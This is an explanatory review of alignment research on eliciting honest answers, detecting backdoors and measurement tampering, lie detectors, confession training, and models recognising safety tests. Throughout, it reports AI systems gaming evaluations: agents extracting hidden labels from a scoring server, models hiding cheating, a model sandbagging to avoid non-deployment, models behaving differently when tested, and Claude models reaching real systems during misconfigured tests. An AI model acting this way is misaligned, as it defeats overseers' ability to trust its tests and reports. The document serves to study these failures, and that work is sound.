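Friedl and his co-authors conclude that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, they compare two goals, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator believes. Both goals lead to the same answers in the training conditions, so an agent that always pursues the second goal passes training perfectly but gives a false answer when the evaluator is wrong. The example of the two fluent Hungarian translators posed the same difficulty.

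The theorem depends mostly on its fourth condition, indifference. The paper calls a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could output either. The theorem therefore shows that developers need some reason to expect the honest agent, but it doesn't show that no such reason exists. Gradient descent might favour honest reporters, or one of the penalties on the reporter's computation might work. Feedback based on the model's internal activity could also distinguish the two agents, because their calculations differ even when their answers agree.

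The paper's abstract states more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. However, the theorem also requires indifference, so it would not apply to developers who scored only behaviour but knew that their search method was more likely to find honest agents.

The theorem also doesn't give a probability. With perfect feedback, the chance of getting an evaluation simulator could be 1% or 99%. Theorem 5.1 is much stronger in this respect, so predictable labelling errors are the more urgent concern. Both theorems assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, so neither addresses the problem of translation.

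### Detecting fake measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied smaller versions of this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They created four datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success even though the intended outcome didn't happen, and tried to build detectors that tell real successes from fake ones.

One set represents the SmartVault as short Python programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond, and lines of code representing a robber and a protector then change the list. Three measurements check the shine of the contents, their hardness, and whether the printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake success, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while other lines overwrite the functions that report shine and print the description.

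Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and a harder untrusted part, where some successes are fake. A detector may train on both parts, but without labels showing which successes in the untrusted part are fake. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing gives 50%. For comparison, the researchers also trained detectors on the true labels.

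| Examples | Measurements | Result without true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that may remove a diamond | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | An auditor's three checks on the money | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Texts that may meet a stated condition | Three features of a rewritten version | The best method beat the baselines but fell well short of the detector with true labels |
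| Functions that may contain a bug | Results of tests | No method clearly beat the baselines |

The paper is inconsistent about how close the diamond methods came to the detector with true labels, so only their advantage over the baselines is clear.

One of the better methods relied on failed attempts at tampering. If a thief hacks only one of two cameras, the videos contradict each other. The researchers trained a detector to recognise the model's internal activity when measurements contradicted each other, then used it to flag cases where the same activity appeared even though all the measurements agreed.

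This probably helps explain the poor results on buggy functions. An ordinary bug often makes a function pass some tests and fail others, so contradictory results are weak evidence of tampering. The fake successes can also be very simple. For example, a function that should add x and y but returns 2x passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

Roger and colleagues used fixed examples, and no AI system was trying to avoid their detectors. If developers rewarded a system for passing such a detector, training would favour tampering that the detector missed. Similarly, penalising a model for revealing in its reasoning that it is cheating can lead it to cheat without revealing it.

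### Predictions that arise for unusual reasons

Christiano's 2022 follow-up for the Alignment Research Center, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, describes a way to detect theft without translating the predictor's concepts. The developers collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. They look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce the prediction that it will appear, and treat this as the normal reason. When the predictor next forecasts that the diamond will appear, they check whether the same explanation applies.

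Normally, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable object. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, the image still doesn't change, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The original explanation would be false even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom, because the diamond didn't stay where it was.

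People only need a method for detecting when the normal reason doesn't apply. They don't have to understand the reason itself, as Erik points out in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*. But the Alignment Research Center did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and thought that finding explanations for large networks might be impossible.

Other researchers have tested simpler detectors without waiting for a definition. EleutherAI's *mad research update* used language models trained to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". A detector of unusual internal activity had an average AUROC of 95%.

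In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose suspected that the detector was partly recognising the names. They gave each rule 16 names, trained detectors on easy questions answered using the accurate rule, and tested them on harder questions with different names. Scores fell on most tasks. The best method averaged 94% on Mistral 7B but only 79% on Llama 3.1 8B, even though it had access to the unlabelled test questions in advance. No detector worked across all the models and tasks.

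EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* links the weaker results on Llama to its internal activity, which differed less between the two rules than Mistral's did. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that detectors estimating how each internal part affected the answer did not consistently beat simpler ones that looked only at activity.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had more success with a different approach. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects its error on various inputs. If two inputs rely on the same internal machinery, their errors should rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is

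the average of Corr(ℓ(z), ℓ(x)) over trusted examples z,

where ℓ is the error under each change. Nobody knows the correct output for x, so the method measures error against the output the model originally gave. A low score means that the trusted examples don't explain the model's behaviour on x.

They tested this on backdoors, which are responses that researchers deliberately train into a model and that appear only after a trigger. The table compares the method's AUROC on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with that of the best of four detectors that use internal activity.

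| Backdoor | Best activity detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase triggers a hostile reply | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| The reply appears if the user is a software engineer | 76.1% | 98.2% |
| Training also hides the backdoor from activity detectors | 91.0% | 100.0% |

The third row is encouraging because the backdoor was built to evade detection, but only by other kinds of detectors, and nobody had trained a model to evade the new method. The new method also needs much more computation than the others, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less, then using the new method to check whatever that detector flags.

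The method depends on trusted examples in which the model gives its answers for normal reasons, and correct answers alone don't guarantee that. It still worked fairly well when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the backdoor's trigger. A model that gave every answer to please its evaluators would be harder to catch, because it would do so on the trusted examples too. The Alignment Research Center hopes that a later switch to deception would still stand out, because the model's answers would stop depending on what it believed was true, as they had during training, and start depending on what served its goal.

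## Getting true answers to questions nobody can check

A developer might want to ask a language model whether a long program contains a hidden security flaw, or whether a research plan is likely to work. The model may have learned enough to answer correctly, but its training rewarded text that people write or approve of, and such text is not always true. Some researchers use debate and similar methods to try to help the judge evaluate the model's answers. Others accept that the judge is weak and try to read the answer from the model's internal activity, train the model on labels that contain mistakes, or reward it for honesty alone.

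### Hiding answers that researchers already have

Researchers cannot measure a method's success on questions nobody can check, so they simulate such questions with ones whose answers they know. They hide the answers from the method and use them only to count its mistakes, as in the tests of tampering detectors.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that are given unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, and a language model that has only been pre-trained. The hard task might be checking solutions to school maths problems, and the easy one saying which of two numbers is larger. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses only the unlabelled examples. *Easy-to-hard generalization* trains the model on the easy labels in the hope that the skill carries over to the hard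 task.

Researchers can also replace the human supervisor with a small model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, as people might one day train a system far more capable than themselves on labels they wrote.

They point out that the experiment is probably easier than the real problem in two ways. GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text by people who could do the tasks, while no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability. Future models will also probably represent human behaviour in detail, including human mistakes, whereas GPT-4 may have learned little that would help it imitate a small model's mistakes. An evaluation simulator is therefore less likely to appear in the experiment than in practice.

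### Probes that look for consistency

A probe is a small formula that reads a model's internal activity and outputs a number. Developers usually train one on labelled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained one without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, works like this:

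1. Take a question such as "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" and write two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No".
2. Record the model's internal activity on each version. Subtract the average over all "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Have the probe turn each result into a probability that the version is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
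4. Adjust the probe to reduce the average loss over all the questions.

The loss for one question is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when either probability is close to zero, so it rewards confidence.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
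| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A probe trained with only the consistency term could answer 0.5 to everything, and one trained with only the confidence term could answer 0 to everything. The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so training can sort answers into two groups without showing which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, which requires labels. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels, in principle.

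Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but when the researchers asked UnifiedQA directly, its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is some evidence that a probe can find the right answer when the model's output is wrong.

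However, the loss does not measure truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property that holds for exactly one version of each question, such as agreement with a professor quoted in the prompt, if it outputs 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the subtraction in step 2.

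Later unsupervised methods look for other kinds of consistency. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an algorithm that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. The paper reports results competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, school maths and judging helpfulness.

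### Three conditions that cause failures

Canavan and colleagues suspected that standard datasets made such methods look better than they are. They built datasets with three inconvenient features that real problems often have, and no method they tested did reliably well on any of the three.

The first is a feature more prominent than truth. The researchers took maths problems with one right and one wrong solution and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing one solution's punctuation shifted most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense shifted it by less than 2, perhaps because models represent these features less strongly than a person's opinion.

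The results were worse for political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, all but one family of methods gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. In reader comments from a news site, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexually explicit content, even when the prompt asked about sexual content.

Unbalanced data also caused problems. Someone looking for sabotage will have mostly harmless examples, and may have no harmful ones. If every claim in the training data is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so subtracting each version's average can remove the signal for truth along with the signal for the last word. Consistency probes did much worse on maths when all the training solutions were correct, as this reasoning predicts, but it doesn't explain why they did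 as well as usual or better when all the solutions were wrong.

The researchers also tested the methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only a probe trained on labelled statements about which number is larger had an AUROC above 75%. It reached 87% on Llama 3.1 70B but only 67% on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The share of safe sequences could not affect this probe, because it never trained on the command data.

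Finally, some questions have no answer that the model could know. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions such as support for gun rights. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores),

with equal numbers of each kind. This is 100% if every opinion gets the average maths score, and 50% if the two kinds of statement get the same spread of scores. Every method scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 80% on the maths.

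*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, describes what went wrong. Some probes had learned to tell maths from politics. Another method, in which the model labelled examples and then used its own labels as a guide for the next round, ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Two remedies helped in some cases. Combining many probes avoided the confusion with political leaning but not with toxicity, and adding labelled easy examples to the consistency loss was also unreliable. The tests did not cover methods that retrain the model, and the dataset, a mixture of arithmetic and political opinion, was unusual. But a method meant for questions nobody can check should at least work when the input includes a quoted opinion.

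### Weak teachers and strong students

When a small model stands in for the human supervisor, the experiment has three steps. Researchers train a small model, the teacher, on true labels and have it label new examples. They train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels. They also train a copy of the large model on true labels, to show how well it could have done. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is

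PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the large model trained on true labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has a PGR of 0.

Students can outperform their teachers because some mistakes are hard to copy. Random mistakes, like those of the weather evaluator who sometimes pressed the wrong button, can't be predicted, so the correct rule still fits the labels best. But if a teacher misjudges every sarcastic sentence, the student can learn to do the same.

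In the GPT-4 experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students almost always outperformed their teachers, but by very different amounts:

| Task | Typical PGR when training directly on the teacher's labels |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | More than 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, and above 0.4 when teacher and student are close in size |
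| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

The low figure for ChatGPT answers is discouraging, because companies train reward models on just this kind of comparison.

The researchers then also rewarded students during training for confidence in their own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It helped less when teacher and student were close in size, and sometimes did harm. A different method, training a series of models of increasing size, helped with chess but not with the ChatGPT comparisons.

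Students also picked up more of their teachers' mistakes as training went on. When the gap between student and teacher was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR, but finding that moment requires true labels.

### Agents that searched for better training methods

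Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI agents improve on these methods. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

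One of the agents' methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) combines a consistency probe with the teacher's labels and reached a PGR of 0.93. The probe separates examples into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so the method chooses the interpretation that agrees with the teacher on most examples. It then trains the student mainly on examples where the probe and the teacher agree. Each supplies information the other lacks, but the method wouldn't catch an error they share.

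The team tested two of the methods on tasks the agents had not used, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, because it relied on the student's untrained judgments, which were much poorer there. The team also tried one of the agents' better ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training systems. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise.

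The agents never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and get back a PGR calculated from those labels. Some extracted the labels by changing the answer to a single example and checking whether the score rose. One agent ignored the teacher on maths and told the student to choose the most common answer to each problem, which was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs against tests and read off the results. The team detected and disqualified such entries. Limiting submissions prevented the problem only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

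Even the honest entries depended on true labels, because the agents kept whatever raised a score computed from those labels. Nobody could run that search on questions without known answers. Developers would have to find a method on tasks they can check and then trust it on tasks they can't, so the mixed results on code and on Sonnet 4 matter more than the 0.97 result.

### Lie detectors that help with labelling

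A lie detector is a probe trained on labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers. Developers could penalise a model whenever the detector flags an answer, but the model might then learn to lie in ways the detector misses, just as models penalised for their written reasoning learned to hide their cheating. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested a less direct use of lie detectors in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026).

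Their method, called SOLiD, uses the detector only while people or models are labelling the training data. The detector reads the original model's internal activity on each answer. Answers it flags go to an expensive, reliable labeller, and the rest go to a cheap one. The rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

The labellers in the experiments were simulated. An honest answer was worth 1, a lie that the detector missed was worth 2, and a flagged lie was worth −1. The standard formula for comparisons then gives the chance that the labeller prefers the lie:

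- for a missed lie, σ(2 − 1), or about 73%
- for a flagged lie, σ(−1 − 1), or about 12%.

A missed lie therefore still gets a higher value than a true answer, so perfectly maximizing reward would lead the system to tell lies the detector misses. The method relies on the reward model not learning to favour these lies. If the detector catches 99% of lies, only one in a hundred gets the high value, so the reward model has few examples from which to learn what missed lies have in common. The developers also limit how far training can move the system from its starting behaviour. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), which introduced the method, found that models lied more as detectors missed more lies.

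The data consist of conversations in which the model has sensitive information. In one, an AI assistant has information that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against, and she asks how preparations are going. An honest answer would include the leak. One deceptive answer covered police patrols and counterprotesters instead, and the detector rated it as almost certainly honest.

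With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were both deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. This is encouraging because the share fell even though larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues think it fell because the larger models were less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. However, they ran few experiments at the largest size, and 14% is still high.

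The detector has to train on data similar to the data it will be used on. The table shows how many honest answers it wrongly flagged when set to catch 90% of lies.

| Detector's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of conversation | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK, a set of questions with pressure to lie | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| Simple true and false facts | 14% | Not reported |

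Each false alarm sends an honest answer to the expensive labeller, so a detector that flags half of the honest answers saves little money. A detector trained on text from other models also did badly on a model's own writing. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the detector flagged more than half of the honest answers at its most sensitive settings.

A less resource-intensive version of the method rejects every flagged answer, and it worked about as well as the original in these tests. But anyone who reads one of these conversations can see what the model is hiding. The experiments therefore don't show whether a detector would work where it would be most useful, which is when only the model knows the truth.

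### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from everything else. After a model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a report. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything uncertain. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way.

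In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model that cheats on the answer might still report the cheating honestly. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Suppose also that denying the cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader of the report. Admitting it then earns more than denying it if that grader can confirm a true confession more than half the time, which should be easy because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated.

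Keeping the rewards separate is essential to this argument. Say the grader confirms true confessions 90% of the time, and the cheat has already earned 1 point for the answer. The expected totals are:

| Report | Rewards kept separate | Confirmed confession cancels the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the cheat | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 |
| Denies it | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |

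OpenAI tested the argument with a grader that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its actual length, and the grader's verdicts on the answers became less accurate during training. The same grader scored the reports, but the reports became more accurate, and by the end they disclosed nearly every failure. A grader that can't find a mistake on its own may still be able to confirm one that somebody points out.

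Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all answers. The share of violations it hid or missed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be 22% if the model misbehaved in 20% of answers, and 5.5% if it misbehaved in 80%.

A model can also err by confessing to something it didn't do. OpenAI attributes most errors of both kinds to confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. When the model failed to confess, it was usually because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't noticed its mistake.

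Barak and colleagues later compared the model's reports from before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, the training made little difference, because it already seldom made false confessions. When the model had misbehaved, the training made it much more likely to say so plainly. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit.

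That result suggests that the incentive argument is weakest for the model's reasons, because a grader can confirm that an answer is wrong much more easily than it can confirm why the model gave it. A grader also scores the report, so Christiano's evaluation simulator would do at least as well on it as an honest reporter. OpenAI hopes that honesty is the easiest way to get a high score, which is plausible when the model can show evidence of what it did. This is less clear for a question such as whether a new drug is safe, because the model may have no evidence that the grader could follow, and if it is mistaken, it has nothing to confess.

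### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Economists have studied how to pay people for honest reports that nobody can verify. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply one of their methods, peer prediction, to language models. Several models answer the same question. A small model, called the expert, then estimates the probability of one model's answer, A_t, before and after it reads another model's answer, A_s. The model that wrote A_s scores

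log P(A_t | A_s) − log P(A_t).

If reading A_s raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the score is about 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the score is about −0.69. The idea is that informative, honest answers help the expert predict what others will say, even if it couldn't answer the question.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it with these scores as the reward. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using that small model as an ordinary judge worked less well, and so did using a judge with 7 billion parameters.

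Qiu and colleagues also prove that if all the models share the same expectations about one another's answers, none can gain by lying while the others are honest. No other stable arrangement gives a higher average reward. A second theorem allows the models' expectations to differ if there are enough models and experts. Neither theorem covers models that coordinate their lies. Models trained on similar text may also share misconceptions, and a popular mistake can predict other models' answers just as well as the truth.

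### Asking for a better evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes the evaluator in each training prompt. To test this, researchers trained a model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and the model was also rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers, by an amount that depended on that level. After training, the researchers asked the model to answer for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a level that never appeared in training.

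Models trained this way accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained on the same rewards without the descriptions and 47.4% for the original model. But the result varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, and three of the nine runs produced models that still tended to agree, as the original model had.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked them for unbiased ones. This raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%, still below the model's 82.0% before training on any slanted articles.

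### Failures that nobody would notice

The researchers could identify the three failed runs because they could do the addition themselves. On a question without a known answer, they would have seen nine models disagree, with no direct way to tell which had failed. If they had trained only one model, they would have had no disagreement to warn them.

The other methods have the same problem. A PGR, a detector's false-alarm rate and OpenAI's 4.4% all come from comparisons with answers or behaviour that somebody could check. Developers have to assume that these results carry over to cases they can't check, and differences between the two kinds of case may be hard to see.

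Suppose a consistency probe has learned to agree with the experts quoted in its prompts. The developers validate it on textbook questions, where those experts are right 95% of the time, so the probe scores 95%. They then use it on open research questions, where the experts are right 60% of the time, and its accuracy falls to 60%. Its loss stays the same because its answers are as consistent and confident as before.

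Harder test sets would catch some of these faults before anyone relied on a method. Canavan and colleagues recommend making them resemble the intended use, such as detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. But no one can assemble a labelled set of those cases, so they warn that a method's weakness might stay hidden until the method fails catastrophically.

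## Judging whether a model is safe from tests

An AI company has to decide whether to release a model before anyone has seen how it behaves when it could do serious damage. That behaviour is the intended property, but measuring it directly would require giving the model a real chance to cause a catastrophe. Developers instead measure proxies and judge what the results imply about that behaviour.

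### Proxies for behaviour when harm is possible

In a behavioural test, testers put a model in an invented situation and record what it does. For example, they might give it access to a simulated company's computers and see whether it goes beyond its instructions. These tests measure the model's behaviour only in situations where its actions have no real consequences.

Developers can also measure a model's internal activity with probes like the lie detectors described above, though researchers have to calibrate the probes on behaviour that somebody could label. The model's written reasoning is another source of evidence, as long as developers don't score it.

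Other evidence comes from experiments on weaker models. Researchers train a fault into a small model, called a *model organism*, and check whether their methods find or remove it. They have ground truth because they planted the fault, but they have to assume that the result holds for a much stronger model whose faults, if any, arose by accident. Weak-to-strong training depends on a similar assumption.

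### Models that recognise a test

Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests. It misbehaves at rate q when it recognises a test and at rate p when it takes the situation to be real. The tests then show a rate of

rq + (1 − r)p.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't think it is being tested. The tests will show misbehaviour in 1% of cases, while users would see it in about 5%. If the model recognises every test, the results don't depend on how it behaves when it thinks it isn't being tested, and more tests of the same kind can't help. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it believes its actions there have no consequences.

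Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models can recognise tests when asked. They showed the models transcripts from a set of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC, the chance that a random test scores higher than a random real use, ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newer models did better than its older ones.

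These figures depend on the method, because questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another. All the models also judged Claude's transcripts to be more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models, regardless of the conversation's purpose.

Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from suspecting one unprompted. *SayDo* (2026) looked for such suspicion in the written reasoning of models that control robots, and *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) collects figures Anthropic published about its own models.

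| Source | What the researchers measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *SayDo* | Written suspicion in hazardous tasks with a single response | 19% |
| *SayDo* | Written suspicion in hazardous tasks where the model sees the effects of its actions and continues | 6% |
| *The Evaluation Differential* | Internal signs of recognition on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | About 26% |
| *The Evaluation Differential* | Internal signs of recognition on a test of destructive coding | 16% |
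| *The Evaluation Differential* | Internal signs of recognition in real conversations | Under 1% |
| *The Evaluation Differential* | Written recognition by Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment test | About 9% |

A model's written remarks about being tested give only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it may recognise one without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests and gives the same warning.

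It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In the robot tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may have made it more careful, or the most obviously dangerous tasks may have prompted both suspicion and care. Suspicion did not always prevent unsafe actions. In one episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation where the right response might be to refuse. It then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

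*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Anthropic found a larger effect when it altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress the model's tendency to remark on being tested. The model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios that offered a temptation. The two findings are compatible if recognizing a test often affects a model's behavior without appearing in its reasoning.

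Training a model to behave safely can make tests of its safety less reliable. According to *The Evaluation Differential*, models that OpenAI and Apollo Research trained not to scheme took fewer covert actions but became more aware of their circumstances. Some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

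In a March review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised them as tests. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Some of the reassurance thus came from use after release, although a safety assessment is supposed to inform the decision to release.

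### Tests that turned out to be real

In a few accidents, developers have seen what models do when harm is possible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

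These cases are hard to interpret because the models had been given reason to think that nothing was real, so their actions might reflect that belief or a willingness to attack real systems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error rather than evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

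Finding all the cases was also hard. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

### Tasks on which human judgement is unreliable

Companies hope that AI agents will do more of the work of making the next models safe. Under one such plan, each generation of agents would help people estimate the probability that the next generation is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, call this estimate an overall safety assessment and argue that it could be badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage the work.

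The argument starts from the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success, while a fuzzy task lacks them and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as telling whether a picture shows a bus. A *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* is a fuzzy task on which people's judgement is systematically wrong.

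Engineers who want a more capable model can train it, measure its ability and adjust the training. Safety researchers can measure only proxies for safety, so they have to judge how much they can infer about a powerful model in use from a result in a simulation or on a small model. If most of them misjudge this in the same direction, consulting more researchers won't correct the mistake.

Training an agent to make these judgements has the same difficulty. Developers might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it would learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent could learn to predict their results perfectly without getting better at designing tests that do.

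Science usually corrects its mistakes through further work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, but experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can rely on this process, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This objection is strongest for models that could cause irreversible harm. With weaker models, companies can and do learn from incidents, and METR learned from the lack of them in its March review.

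Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to be harder to spot, partly because training on human approval leaves in place the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review, and later work might rest on arguments that no person can follow.

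The paper doesn't measure how often people or agents make these errors. It suggests testing agents on finished research projects that are too recent to be in their training data. The answers would be known, though such projects might still be easier to judge than a new model's safety.

### Five tests with one flaw

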